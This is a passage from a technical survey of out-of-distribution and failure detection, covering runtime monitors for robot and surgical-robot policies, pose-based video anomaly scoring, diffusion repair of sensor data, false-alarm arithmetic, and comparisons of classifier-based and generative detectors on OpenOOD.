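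Computing logpZO took 0.033 to 0.040 seconds per time step on an A6000 GPU. STAC, an earlier monitor, took 1.45 seconds because it samples 256 possible action sequences at every step and checks whether they agree with those from the step before. In nearly all the simulated tests, STAC raised its alarm only after a successful run would have ended. Xu and colleagues left STAC out of the real-robot tests because it was too slow.

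With a threshold set on runs under normal conditions, most methods did worse on real-robot runs that started from an unfamiliar condition. In some cases they flagged nearly all the successful runs. Setting the threshold on successful runs under the new conditions helped, but an operator can't collect those runs in advance for a change nobody expected.

### Combining observations with actions

An unfamiliar scene doesn't always cause a failure. A robot that has seen only white towels may still fold a green one correctly. FIPER (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, 2025) therefore checks the robot's actions for a second warning sign.

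The first signal comes from random network distillation, which doesn't use a generative model. It takes a network $g$ with fixed random weights and trains another network $f$ to predict its output on observations from successful runs. The prediction error

$$s(O)=\|f(O)-g(O)\|$$

tends to be larger for observations unlike those in training.

The second signal measures how uncertain the robot's actions are. FIPER samples a batch of possible action sequences from the robot's own model and estimates their entropy at each future step. Entropy is a better measure than variance because a robot can have two very different good options, such as passing an obstacle on the left or the right. The sampled actions then have high variance but low entropy, because they form two tight groups. When the model has no clear plan, the actions are scattered and the entropy is high.

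FIPER adds up each signal over a short window and raises an alarm only when both totals exceed their thresholds. Römer and colleagues tested it on five tasks, including stacking blocks, folding a rope into a pretzel shape and pushing a chair. The table shows the average results for different rules. Detection time is the share of the maximum run length that passed before the alarm.

| Alarm when | Threshold | Failures caught | Successful runs flagged | Detection time |
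|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both signals are high | varies over time, with guarantee | 72% | 16% | 0.47 |
| Both signals are high | varies over time, no guarantee | 91% | 35% | 0.30 |
| Either signal is high | constant, with guarantee | 93% | 57% | 0.20 |
| Either signal is high | varies over time, no guarantee | 100% | 95% | 0.02 |

The main results use the rule in the second row, which has a balanced accuracy of 78%, compared with 69% for logpZO on the same tasks. But it flags about a third of successful runs, and the conformal guarantee doesn't cover it. Römer and colleagues also chose the window length and threshold type that gave each method its best results across these tasks, so performance on a new task could be worse.

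### Monitors for general-purpose robot models

Newer robot models handle many tasks and follow written instructions. They often cope with unfamiliar scenes, so novelty is a weaker sign of failure. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies*, Römer, Seeliger and colleagues (2026) instead measure disagreement between copies of the model fine-tuned separately on the same data in different orders.

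These models generate actions by flow matching, so the monitor can compare the copies' velocities during generation. The comparison rests on an identity for two ideal flow models with velocities $u^1$ and $u^2$:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p^1\,\|\,p^2)=\int_0^1\frac{s}{1-s}\;\mathbb E\,\|u^1_s-u^2_s\|^2\,ds.$$

Here $s$ runs from 0 (noise) to 1 (a finished action), and the average is over points the first model passes through. The difference in velocities therefore measures how far apart the two models' distributions are, without a likelihood calculation.

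The new monitor's balanced accuracy averaged 72% over two simulated benchmarks and a set of real tasks, such as placing a toy brick in a drawer. The best earlier method, logpZO, averaged 64%. Most of the gain came from fewer false alarms. The new monitor flagged 19% of successful runs, compared with 42% for logpZO.

Römer and colleagues also measured how much time each version adds each time the real robot generates actions. The unmonitored model takes about 170 milliseconds, judging by the reported ratios.

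| Models compared | Points along the flow | Actions in batch | Balanced accuracy | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 8 | 78% | 251 ms |
| 2 | 4 | 8 | 73% | 89 ms |
| 2 | 1 | 8 | 72% | 49 ms |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 70% | 32 ms |
| 1, plus a copy with random changes to its weights | 1 | 1 | 68% | 29 ms |

Going from four models to two saves 162 milliseconds and lowers accuracy by five percentage points. Using just one action and one point along the flow saves another 57 milliseconds, lowers accuracy by three more points, and removes the need for a second trained model. For a robot with a tight deadline, the faster versions keep most of the accuracy, but even the best version still makes many mistakes.

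### A test with a surgical robot

FoMo-FD monitors short sequences of video, which can reveal failures that look normal in any single frame. In *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling*, Huang, Cai and colleagues (2026) trained a flow model to predict image features four time steps ahead from recent images and the robot's commands. To score a run, the detector takes the features of the images the camera actually recorded, follows the flow back to noise and measures the squared distance from the centre, as logpZO does. One large, accurate solver step is enough and takes four network evaluations.

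The tests covered picking up a needle and placing a ring on a post in simulation, and pulling back tissue and inserting a tube with a real robot. Huang and colleagues used the 19-run threshold described above. With the camera on the robot's wrist, FoMo-FD caught 95.6% of 320 failed runs and raised false alarms in two of 80 successful ones (2.5%). At the same false-alarm rate, logpZO caught 61.9%. With a fixed camera, FoMo-FD caught only 46.2%, probably because the tool and the object it touches are harder to see.

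Huang and colleagues also tried other OOD scores with the same trained model. The error of a single prediction detected 19.7% of failures from the wrist camera, and the spread of 16 sampled predictions detected 4.1%. A single prediction can be wrong even when the robot is doing well, because several outcomes may be normal. The spread measures how uncertain the model is about what will happen, without comparing its predictions with the actual outcome. Here, generating samples took more computation than following the flow back once and worked far worse.

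For failures that the detector had caught in the main test, the alarm came an average of 0.98 seconds after the failure started. Network speed accounts for only part of that delay, because the OOD score also takes time to rise above the threshold. Needle drops took 0.44 seconds to detect, while runs with an unfamiliar starting position took 3.44 seconds.

All of these results come from recorded runs on synthetic tissue. Huang and colleagues deliberately caused 230 of the 320 failures. The wrist-camera detector caught 98.7% of those but 87.8% of the natural failures, so the lower figure may be a better guide to actual use.

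### Scoring body poses in video

Surveillance video leaves little time per frame, but a detector can reduce the work by analysing only how people move. *STEP* (Micorek, Koziński and Possegger, 2026) takes the positions of 18 points on each person's body over 12 frames, which gives 432 numbers. It compresses these to 48 by keeping the directions in which normal movements vary most, then rescales the 48 so that each has the same variance.

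A small network $f$ estimates the energy of the result, which is the negative log density up to a constant. Training adds noise and matches the gradient of $f$ to the direction of that noise, so the network learns the score function indirectly. Scoring a person doesn't require the gradient. STEP evaluates $f$ at several noise levels $\sigma_i$, standardizes each value with its average $\bar E_i$ and standard deviation $S_i$ on normal data, and keeps the largest:

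$$\text{OOD score}(x)=c(x)\,\max_i\frac{f(z,\sigma_i)-\bar E_i}{S_i}.$$

Here $z$ is the compressed representation of the movement, and $c(x)$, between 0 and 1, is the pose extractor's confidence in the body positions. This is essentially the likelihood rule from earlier sections, applied to 48 well-behaved numbers instead of thousands of pixels.

On a GTX 1080, an old consumer graphics card, STEP scored about 1,026 frames per second with 50 people in each frame, and 618 with 100 people. These speeds exclude the time another program needs to find the people, track them and extract their poses. Micorek and colleagues acknowledge that this earlier step takes most of the total time, so a complete surveillance system would be slower.

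STEP had an AUROC of 0.901 on UBnormal, a set of computer-generated videos, compared with 0.779 for the best earlier pose-based method. On ShanghaiTech, which contains real footage, the gain was much smaller, from 0.859 to 0.862. The UBnormal result benefited from validation videos with labelled anomalies, which Micorek and colleagues used to choose settings and decide when to stop training.

Removing the confidence weight lowered AUROC on UBnormal from 0.904 to 0.840 in a single training run. The weight prevents a badly extracted pose from looking like strange behaviour, but it also lowers the OOD score of a person who is behaving strangely while partly hidden. STEP can't recognise anomalies that depend on objects, such as someone leaving a bag behind. It also flagged a pedestrian for walking backwards, which is unusual but harmless.

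### Diffusion on one processor core

TADR runs a diffusion model without a graphics processor, but it repairs data for a detector and does not detect anomalies itself. Factory sensors often lose several seconds of readings when a network connection drops. The usual remedy is to fill the gap with values from a model trained on normal data. Park, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Just Impute, Detect*, point out that this can replace an anomaly with normal-looking values. A reconstruction detector relies on the same effect, but it compares the result with the original readings, which are missing here.

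TADR trains the repair model with a fixed detector. The model learns to restore normal readings and to keep the detector's scores high when the window contains an artificial anomaly. On one server's data with 40% of each window missing, this raised the F1 score by 0.338 compared with no repair. The gain disappeared on three of the four full datasets, either because most channels held on-off commands or because the detector found most anomalies without repair.

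With ten denoising steps, repairing a window of 100 readings took 41.4 milliseconds on one core of a server processor. If each sensor stream needs a new result every second, one core can serve

$$\frac{1000}{41.4}\approx 24$$

streams. With 50 steps it takes 205.6 milliseconds and can serve about five. Going from 50 steps to ten did not reduce accuracy measurably for TADR, but it lowered the F1 score of CSDI, an ordinary diffusion model for filling gaps, from 0.628 to 0.426. Park and colleagues suggest that TADR tolerates fewer steps because its training also uses estimates from a single step.

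With only two steps, the repaired readings were badly distorted, but the F1 score was 0.695. A detector can therefore score well even when its repairs are poor, so Park and colleagues also report the reconstruction error.

The count of 24 streams covers only the repair and leaves no time for the detector that follows. It also comes from a server processor. Park and colleagues did not test TADR on the small computers found in factories, whose cores are usually slower, but CM3D-AD was timed on such computers and took seconds per object. Converting some of TADR's calculations to 8-bit numbers while it ran increased its time to 47.3 milliseconds, because the conversion did not apply to the convolutions that make up most of the computation.

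### How false alarms add up

A detector that runs continuously makes so many decisions that even a small error rate produces many false alarms. FPR95 assumes a threshold that rejects 5% of familiar inputs. A camera at 30 frames per second records 108,000 frames an hour, so this threshold would flag

$$0.05\times108{,}000=5{,}400$$

normal frames every hour. To average one false alarm a day, the detector could flag only about one normal frame in 2.6 million.

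Neighbouring frames look alike, so the 5,400 flagged frames would probably form a smaller number of longer alarms. A system can also require several flagged frames in a row before raising an alarm. If frames were independent, five in a row would occur by chance only about once every 30 hours. But whatever makes one normal frame look strange is likely to affect the next few, so the improvement would be much smaller. Waiting for more frames also delays real alarms. Similarly, FIPER's window greatly reduces false alarms but slightly slows detection.

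For robots, false alarms are most usefully counted per run. If a robot repeats a 30-second task all day, a false-alarm rate of 5% per successful run would stop it unnecessarily about six times an hour. The 35% rate measured for FIPER's main setting would stop it about 42 times an hour. An operator might accept the 5% rate for a dangerous task, but a 35% rate would make the robot nearly useless.

The LHC has far stricter limits. A threshold that flagged 5% of ordinary collisions would select two million per second, twenty times as many as Level 1 can pass on in total. A trigger limited to 1,000 collisions per second can accept only one in 40,000, and GELATO's target of 500 per second allows one in 80,000. An AUROC of 0.85 is a poor guide to performance at such thresholds, so CMS compares its triggers by the share of simulated signals they keep at a fixed rate.

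A false alarm at the LHC uses only some storage and processing time, and the data can still be useful even if nearly all the collisions that the triggers select turn out to be ordinary. In other settings, a false alarm forces a robot to stop or a security guard to look at a screen.

The amount of familiar data also limits how strict a threshold can be. With $N$ successful runs, the lowest false-alarm rate that the conformal method can guarantee is

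$$\frac{1}{N+1}.$$

With the 19 runs used for the surgical robot, the lowest possible guarantee is 5%, and a guarantee of 0.1% would require 999 runs. The LHC produces four million collisions in a tenth of a second, of which about 100 would exceed a threshold of one in 40,000. Recording enough unselected collisions takes longer than a tenth of a second, but CMS can still measure very low rates that a hospital or factory could not check before putting a detector into service.

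## Comparison with classifier-based detectors

Many systems that need an OOD detector already run a classifier, such as one that sorts scans by disease. The classifier's output gives an OOD score with almost no extra computation, because the network has to process the input anyway. A generative detector usually adds a second network to train and at least one more pass per input. To be worth using, it must detect more OOD inputs than the classifier or do something the classifier can't.

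### Four scores from a classifier

A classifier turns an input $x$ into a list of features $h$, and then into one number per class, called a logit. The softmax function converts the logits $\ell_1,\dots,\ell_K$ into probabilities:

$$p(k\mid x)=\frac{e^{\ell_k}}{\sum_j e^{\ell_j}}.$$

The table defines four common OOD scores. Here $\mu_k$ is the average of the training features in class $k$, and $\Sigma$ is their covariance around these averages.

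| Name | OOD score |
|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability (MSP) | $-\max_k p(k\mid x)$ |
| Energy | $-\log\sum_k e^{\ell_k}$ |
| Mahalanobis distance | $\min_k\,(h-\mu_k)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu_k)$ |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | distance from $h$ to, for example, the 50th closest training features |

Energy can separate images that MSP scores the same. Suppose one image has logits of 5, 1 and 0, and another has 2, −2 and −3. The differences between the logits are the same, so both images have a top probability of 0.976 and therefore the same MSP score. Their energies are −5.02 and −2.02, and the second image's higher energy marks it as more likely to be out-of-distribution.

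Zhang and colleagues timed the detectors in OpenOOD v1.5 on batches of 200 ImageNet images. MSP added almost nothing to the classifier's running time, while nearest-neighbour search and several other methods increased it by orders of magnitude. Nearest-neighbour search also needs the training features in memory. For ImageNet's 1.2 million training images and a ResNet-50 classifier with 2,048 features, these take about 10 GB in 32-bit numbers. The class averages and covariance matrix for Mahalanobis distance take about 25 MB. Storing features also creates a privacy risk, because an attacker may be able to use them to recover information about the training images.

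### Results on OpenOOD

OpenOOD v1.5 (final version October 2024) compares about 40 methods. The table gives near-OOD and then far-OOD AUROCs for some of those that work with an ordinary trained classifier.

| OOD score | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet, 200 classes | ImageNet, 1,000 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.880 / 0.907 | 0.803 / 0.778 | 0.833 / 0.901 | 0.760 / 0.852 |
| Energy | 0.876 / 0.912 | 0.809 / 0.798 | 0.825 / 0.909 | 0.759 / 0.895 |
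| Mahalanobis | 0.842 / 0.897 | 0.587 / 0.694 | 0.619 / 0.747 | 0.554 / 0.743 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 0.898 / 0.922 | 0.802 / 0.829 | 0.826 / 0.881 | 0.770 / 0.864 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.906 / 0.930 | 0.802 / 0.824 | 0.816 / 0.932 | 0.711 / 0.902 |
| ASH | 0.753 / 0.785 | 0.782 / 0.806 | 0.824 / 0.939 | 0.782 / 0.957 |

No method is best on every benchmark. ASH, which removes most of the feature values before computing the logits, is the best of these on the full ImageNet and the worst on CIFAR-10. Relative Mahalanobis subtracts the distance to a single Gaussian fitted to all the training features from the ordinary Mahalanobis distance, much as a likelihood ratio subtracts a background model's score. This raises near-OOD AUROC on the full ImageNet from 0.554 to 0.770.

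These detectors also react to harmless changes. When Zhang and colleagues added corrupted, redrawn and newly collected pictures of the familiar classes to the ID test data, most methods' near-OOD AUROC on ImageNet fell by more than 10%.

Newer tests confirm that the ranking depends on the classifier. In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) ran 21 detectors on 56 ResNet-50 classifiers that differed only in how they were trained. Detection improved with classification accuracy up to a point, then got worse as advanced training methods raised accuracy further. *Vendi Novelty Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) repeats the OpenOOD ImageNet test with a transformer, Swin-T. ASH's average AUROC is 0.454, worse than guessing, compared with 0.825 for MSP. The paper's detector, VNS, has an average FPR95 of 39.2%, compared with 51.6% for nearest neighbours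 and 57.9% for MSP.

*Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) presents a harder test, built from images in ImageNet's own validation set. No pairing of the 21 detectors with the eight classifiers had an FPR95 below 64.4%. The classifier that did best on other datasets had an average FPR95 of 21.2% on those and 65.0% on this one. A Mahalanobis-type score was the best or within 2.3 percentage points of the best for every classifier, although plain Mahalanobis distance did badly on OpenOOD's ResNets.

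### Generative detectors on the same data

Zhang and colleagues left generative detectors out of OpenOOD, judging them generally less competitive and noting that none had yet worked at the scale of ImageNet. They did include OpenGAN, which uses a GAN's discriminator on the classifier's features. Its AUROC on CIFAR-10 was 0.537 for near-OOD images and 0.546 for far-OOD images.

The fairest comparisons give both kinds of detector the same features. The two studies described earlier that computed diffusion likelihoods on features had mixed results. Ding and colleagues' method matched the best of the established detectors on ViT features but fell behind on convolutional ones. The likelihood in *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* came close to the leading detectors on CIFAR-10 but fell far behind them on 200 ImageNet classes, where its far-OOD AUROC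 was 0.638, compared with 0.939 for ASH.

The second comparison, by researchers in Tartu, also included a score that uses both models. For each of the classifier's five most likely classes, the diffusion model is conditioned on that class and estimates the noise in a heavily noised copy of the features. The input counts as familiar if one class gives a much smaller error than the other four. With 20 noise samples per class, this takes 100 passes through a small network. On the 200 ImageNet classes, the score had a near-OOD AUROC of 0.809, compared with 0.522 for the likelihood. But MSP with temperature scaling, which divides the logits by a constant, reached 0.837 without a diffusion model and also beat the 100-pass score in the other five tests.

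Detectors that run a diffusion model on pixels have no comparably fair test. Javid and colleagues compare DUO only with other generative detectors. Setting its results beside the Tartu paper's gives a rough idea, with CIFAR-10 as the familiar data in both:

| Detector | Against CIFAR-100 | Against SVHN |
|---|---|---|
| DUO | 0.876 | 0.986 |
| MSP with temperature scaling | 0.872 | 0.917 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.897 | 0.927 |

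The classifier was trained on labels, which DUO doesn't use, and the test images differed, so small gaps between their scores mean little. DUO's lead on house numbers is too large to be explained by these differences. On ImageNet, the classifier-based detector MSP scored higher, averaging 0.833 on NINCO and SSB-hard in OpenOOD. The one-pass detector CFS, which Rouzoumka and colleagues tested on 200 classes, averaged 0.596 on the same two collections.

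Outside images, a generative detector has beaten scores from a supervised model. *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Molecular Complexes via Diffusion Models for Irregular Graphs* (2025) treats whole protein families as out-of-distribution. It trains a diffusion model without labels and detects these families using features of the path from input to noise. This method outperformed every baseline, including some built on GEMS, a supervised model that predicts how strongly molecules bind to proteins. However, GEMS's internal features may separate the data better for some kinds of distribution shift.

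### The case against classifier scores

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, by researchers at New York University and Capital One, argues that neither kind of detector measures what it should. A classifier learns only the features that separate its own classes. The researchers trained a classifier on images of airplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. The features of dogs and cats overlapped almost completely, and Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of 0.537.

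Even when the features contain the difference, which ones are useful isn't known in advance. Keeping only the most useful directions in feature space for a given out-of-distribution dataset raised the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 percentage points on average. But finding those directions required out-of-distribution examples, and the directions chosen for one dataset made detection worse on others.

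MSP and energy have a different weakness, because they measure uncertainty about the label. A classifier can have low confidence on an ordinary ImageNet picture that shows several objects and high confidence on a foreign picture. For example, a classifier of cars and trucks labelled dogs as trucks with high confidence. Across 14 ImageNet classifiers and three foreign datasets, MSP missed an average of 66.5% of foreign images when its threshold accepted 95% of familiar ones. Ensembles don't remove the problem, because their members also measure uncertainty about labels, and the members agree more as the familiar training data grow.

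### The case against generative scores

A generative model does estimate how the familiar data are distributed. The objection is that a detector needs to know something else, namely how likely it is that an input came from a different distribution. Write $p(x)$ for the familiar density, $q(x)=p(x\mid\text{OOD})$ for the foreign one and $\pi$ for the share of inputs that are foreign. Bayes' rule gives

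$$P(\text{OOD}\mid x)=\frac{\pi q(x)}{\pi q(x)+(1-\pi)p(x)}.$$

Dividing the numerator and denominator by $p(x)$ shows that this probability depends on $x$ only through the ratio $q(x)/p(x)$, and increases with it. By the Neyman-Pearson lemma, ranking inputs by this ratio also detects the largest possible share of out-of-distribution inputs at every false-alarm rate. Knowing $p(x)$ determines only the denominator of the ratio. A change of coordinates also alters $p(x)$ but not the ratio.

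The researchers' example takes familiar values from a Gaussian with mean 0 and foreign values from one with mean 2, both with variance 1. The logarithm of the ratio is

$$\log\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}=-\frac{(x-2)^2}{2}+\frac{x^2}{2}=2x-2.$$

The best detector therefore flags large values of $x$. Because 2 and −2 have the same familiar density, 0.054, a detector that uses only $p(x)$ treats them alike. But the ratio of foreign to familiar density is 7.4 at 2 and 0.0025 at −2. If half of all inputs were foreign, an input of 2 would have an 88% chance of being foreign, and an input of −2 would have a 0.2% chance.

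Ranking by the ratio gives an AUROC of 0.921. Ranking by the true familiar density, which is equivalent to ranking by distance from 0, gives 0.855. As in the earlier example, a model whose mean lies far to the left gives a higher AUROC than the true one. Its AUROC approaches its highest value as the mean goes to minus infinity and its fit to the familiar data worsens without limit.

The researchers tested for the same conflict in trained models with three experiments. In the first, they fitted a mixture of Gaussians to a ResNet-50's ImageNet features, with one cluster per class and a shared covariance, which is the density model behind Mahalanobis distance. They then moved the covariance step by step towards the identity matrix, which does not reflect how the features vary. With each step, the mixture fitted the ImageNet features worse but detected out-of-distribution images better.

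The second experiment used RealNVP, a normalizing flow, trained at several sizes on CelebA faces and tested on CIFAR-10. The models with the worst fit were poor at detecting out-of-distribution images. As the fit improved, AUROC rose and then fell.

The third used a Diffusion Transformer trained on ImageNet at 256 by 256 pixels and took its denoising error as the OOD score. It did fairly well on photographs of plants and animals from iNaturalist but failed badly on textures. The transformer could often restore noised textures accurately, although it had never trained on them.

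The mixture experiment isolates the objection well because only the covariance changes. But the flow and the transformer also have the biases towards simple or easily restored images described earlier, so their results don't show how much of their failure comes from the missing foreign density.

The objection also applies to typicality, because somebody has to choose which property should be typical. In a standard Gaussian with 3,072 dimensions, the centre has length 0, which is practically impossible for a sample, but its average coordinate is ordinary. A point whose coordinates all equal 1 has the expected length of 55.4, but its average coordinate is 55 standard deviations from the expected value of 0.

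A density can also capture distinctions that are irrelevant to the user. Suppose half the familiar photographs show dogs of 1,000 equally common breeds and half show cats of 10 equally common breeds. A model that learns breed frequencies gives each dog breed a hundredth of the probability of each cat breed. A detector using that density would then score dogs as far more unusual than cats, even though both are familiar.

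### What every detector has to assume

One reply is that any detector built without foreign examples must depend on an assumption about $q(x)$. For MSP, the assumption is that the classifier is less confident on foreign inputs, and for Mahalanobis distance, it is that their features lie far from every class. A density detector depends, in effect, on foreign inputs being spread evenly, which is the condition in the Tartu paper's proof that plain likelihood is the best score. The paper also cites a 2022 theorem by Zhen Fang and colleagues that no method can learn from familiar data alone to detect every kind of foreign input perfectly.

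We can test this reply with the Gaussian example. In the table, the familiar data still has mean 0, and there is a second kind of foreign data, spread evenly between −10 and 10. The misfit is the KL divergence from the true familiar distribution.

| Model's mean | Misfit (nats) | AUROC, foreign mean 2 | AUROC, foreign values spread evenly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.883 |
| 0 (the truth) | 0 | 0.855 | 0.920 |
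| −1 | 0.5 | 0.919 | 0.883 |
| −3 | 4.5 | 0.921 | 0.700 |

When the foreign values are evenly spread, the true model is the best detector and a worse fit lowers accuracy. When the foreign mean is 2, one of the two models with a misfit of 0.5 is useless and the other is nearly perfect, depending on which side they err. A model with its mean at −1 does well only because the foreign values happen to lie on the right, and choosing it deliberately would require knowing that in advance.

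The reply therefore holds, but whether real foreign inputs are spread evenly enough is an empirical question. They are not in pixel space, as noted earlier, and the evidence from feature space is mixed. On the CIFAR-10 classifier's features, the Tartu researchers' diffusion model had a near-OOD AUROC of 0.873, compared with 0.692 for a single Gaussian and 0.596 for kernel density estimation, which places a small bump of density on every training point. In one of their training runs, the likelihoods of familiar and foreign inputs were inseparable after 59 passes through the data and well separated after 1,999. Ding and colleagues also found that better density models were better detectors. But the Gaussian mixture on ResNet-50 features showed the opposite, and a single Gaussian beat the diffusion model on 200 ImageNet classes.

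Training on foreign examples can replace the assumption, but only for inputs like those examples. The New York researchers trained a classifier on keyboards, porcupines and a third "anything else" class containing cups and skyscrapers. It recognised bottles and cans as foreign but not hamsters and mice, which look more like porcupines. In OpenOOD, training with foreign examples raised near-OOD AUROC on CIFAR-100 to 0.883, much higher than any score in the table above, because the examples resembled one of the test sets. On far-OOD images, AUROC reached only 0.814, below both relative Mahalanobis and nearest neighbours.

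Such tuning can also make a detector look better than it is. *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (2026) examines detectors that combine signals from a classifier and learn the combination from images in the same foreign dataset used to test them. Testing on different images from that dataset doesn't reveal the problem. When the researchers held out the whole dataset from tuning, the gains from more elaborate combinations disappeared. Choosing a single constant on OpenOOD's separate validation data did not inflate results in this way.

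### When a generative detector earns its cost

The case for generative models is strongest when a system has no classifier and no labels. A factory may have a million pictures of good products but no classes to sort them into, and many sensor readings and particle collisions also lack classes. But a lack of labels isn't enough to justify a generative model, since nearest neighbours did about as well as diffusion likelihood on features from DINOv2, an encoder trained without labels. A generative model is more useful where no such encoder exists, as with molecules or data from unusual instruments.

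Another reason to use a generative model is to see where an input is abnormal. MSP gives one number for a whole image, whereas comparing an image with its reconstruction gives a value for each pixel, as does comparing velocities in Flow Mismatching. An inspector can then check a marked scratch instead of searching the whole product. Nearest-neighbour distances can also locate defects if the detector computes them for each patch of the image, so this advantage isn't exclusive to generative models.

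The computing requirements change most when the system already contains a generative model. A robot that plans with a diffusion model already has a trained model, and a monitor can reuse its samples or internal features. Javid and colleagues applied DUO to existing diffusion planners for simulated robots without retraining them. For systems without such a model, they say DUO's main limitation is the need to train one on the familiar data, particularly when data are scarce.

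A detector can also combine a classifier with a generative model. DiffGuard, for example, regenerates each image conditioned on the label the classifier predicts. This adds a chain of denoising steps for every image, unless a faster test first filters out the images that don't need it.

### A cheap test before an expensive one

Suppose a classifier's MSP checks every input and sends the most suspicious 5% to DUO, which takes 280 milliseconds. If MSP's own time is negligible, the average added time is

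$$0.05\times280=14\text{ milliseconds}.$$

Each input sent to DUO still takes 280 milliseconds, so the design helps a service that handles many inputs but not a robot that must react to each one within 100 milliseconds.

The worst-case delay is 280 milliseconds only if DUO is idle when a frame arrives. A camera that records 30 frames per second would send DUO 1.5 frames per second on average, which take 0.42 seconds to process. If mud covers the lens, MSP may flag all 30 frames, and DUO then needs 8.4 seconds to process each second of video. If MSP flags ten frames in a row, DUO finishes the tenth about 2.5 seconds after that frame arrives. Out-of-distribution inputs often come in such runs, so the queue grows when a quick result matters most.

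The first test also limits what the system can catch. With the 66.5% average miss rate for MSP, out of 100,000 inputs that include 100 foreign ones, about 34 foreign and 5,000 familiar inputs reach the second detector. Suppose it catches 90% of the foreign ones and wrongly flags 5% of the familiar ones, independently of MSP. About 30 of its 280 alarms are then real, or about one in nine, compared with about one in 150 for MSP alone, but 70 of the 100 foreign inputs still go undetected. If both detectors make mistakes on the same familiar inputs, false alarms fall by less.

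Loosening the first threshold catches more foreign images but also sends more familiar ones to the second stage. OpenOOD reports the percentage of familiar images a detector flags when it catches 95% of the foreign ones. When the familiar images come from 200 ImageNet classes and the foreign ones are near-OOD, relative Mahalanobis flags 54% of the familiar images, which would raise the average added time from 14 to about 151 milliseconds. When the familiar images come from CIFAR-10 and the foreign ones are far-OOD, nearest neighbours flags 24%, which would make the average added time about 68 milliseconds, plus the time for the search.

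Setting two thresholds on the faster detector's score can shorten the queue for the second detector. The system accepts inputs that score below the lower threshold, rejects those above the upper one, and sends only the rest to the second detector. It could then immediately reject frames from a muddy lens if their scores are high enough. It would still accept dogs that the classifier confidently labels as trucks, because their scores fall below the lower threshold.
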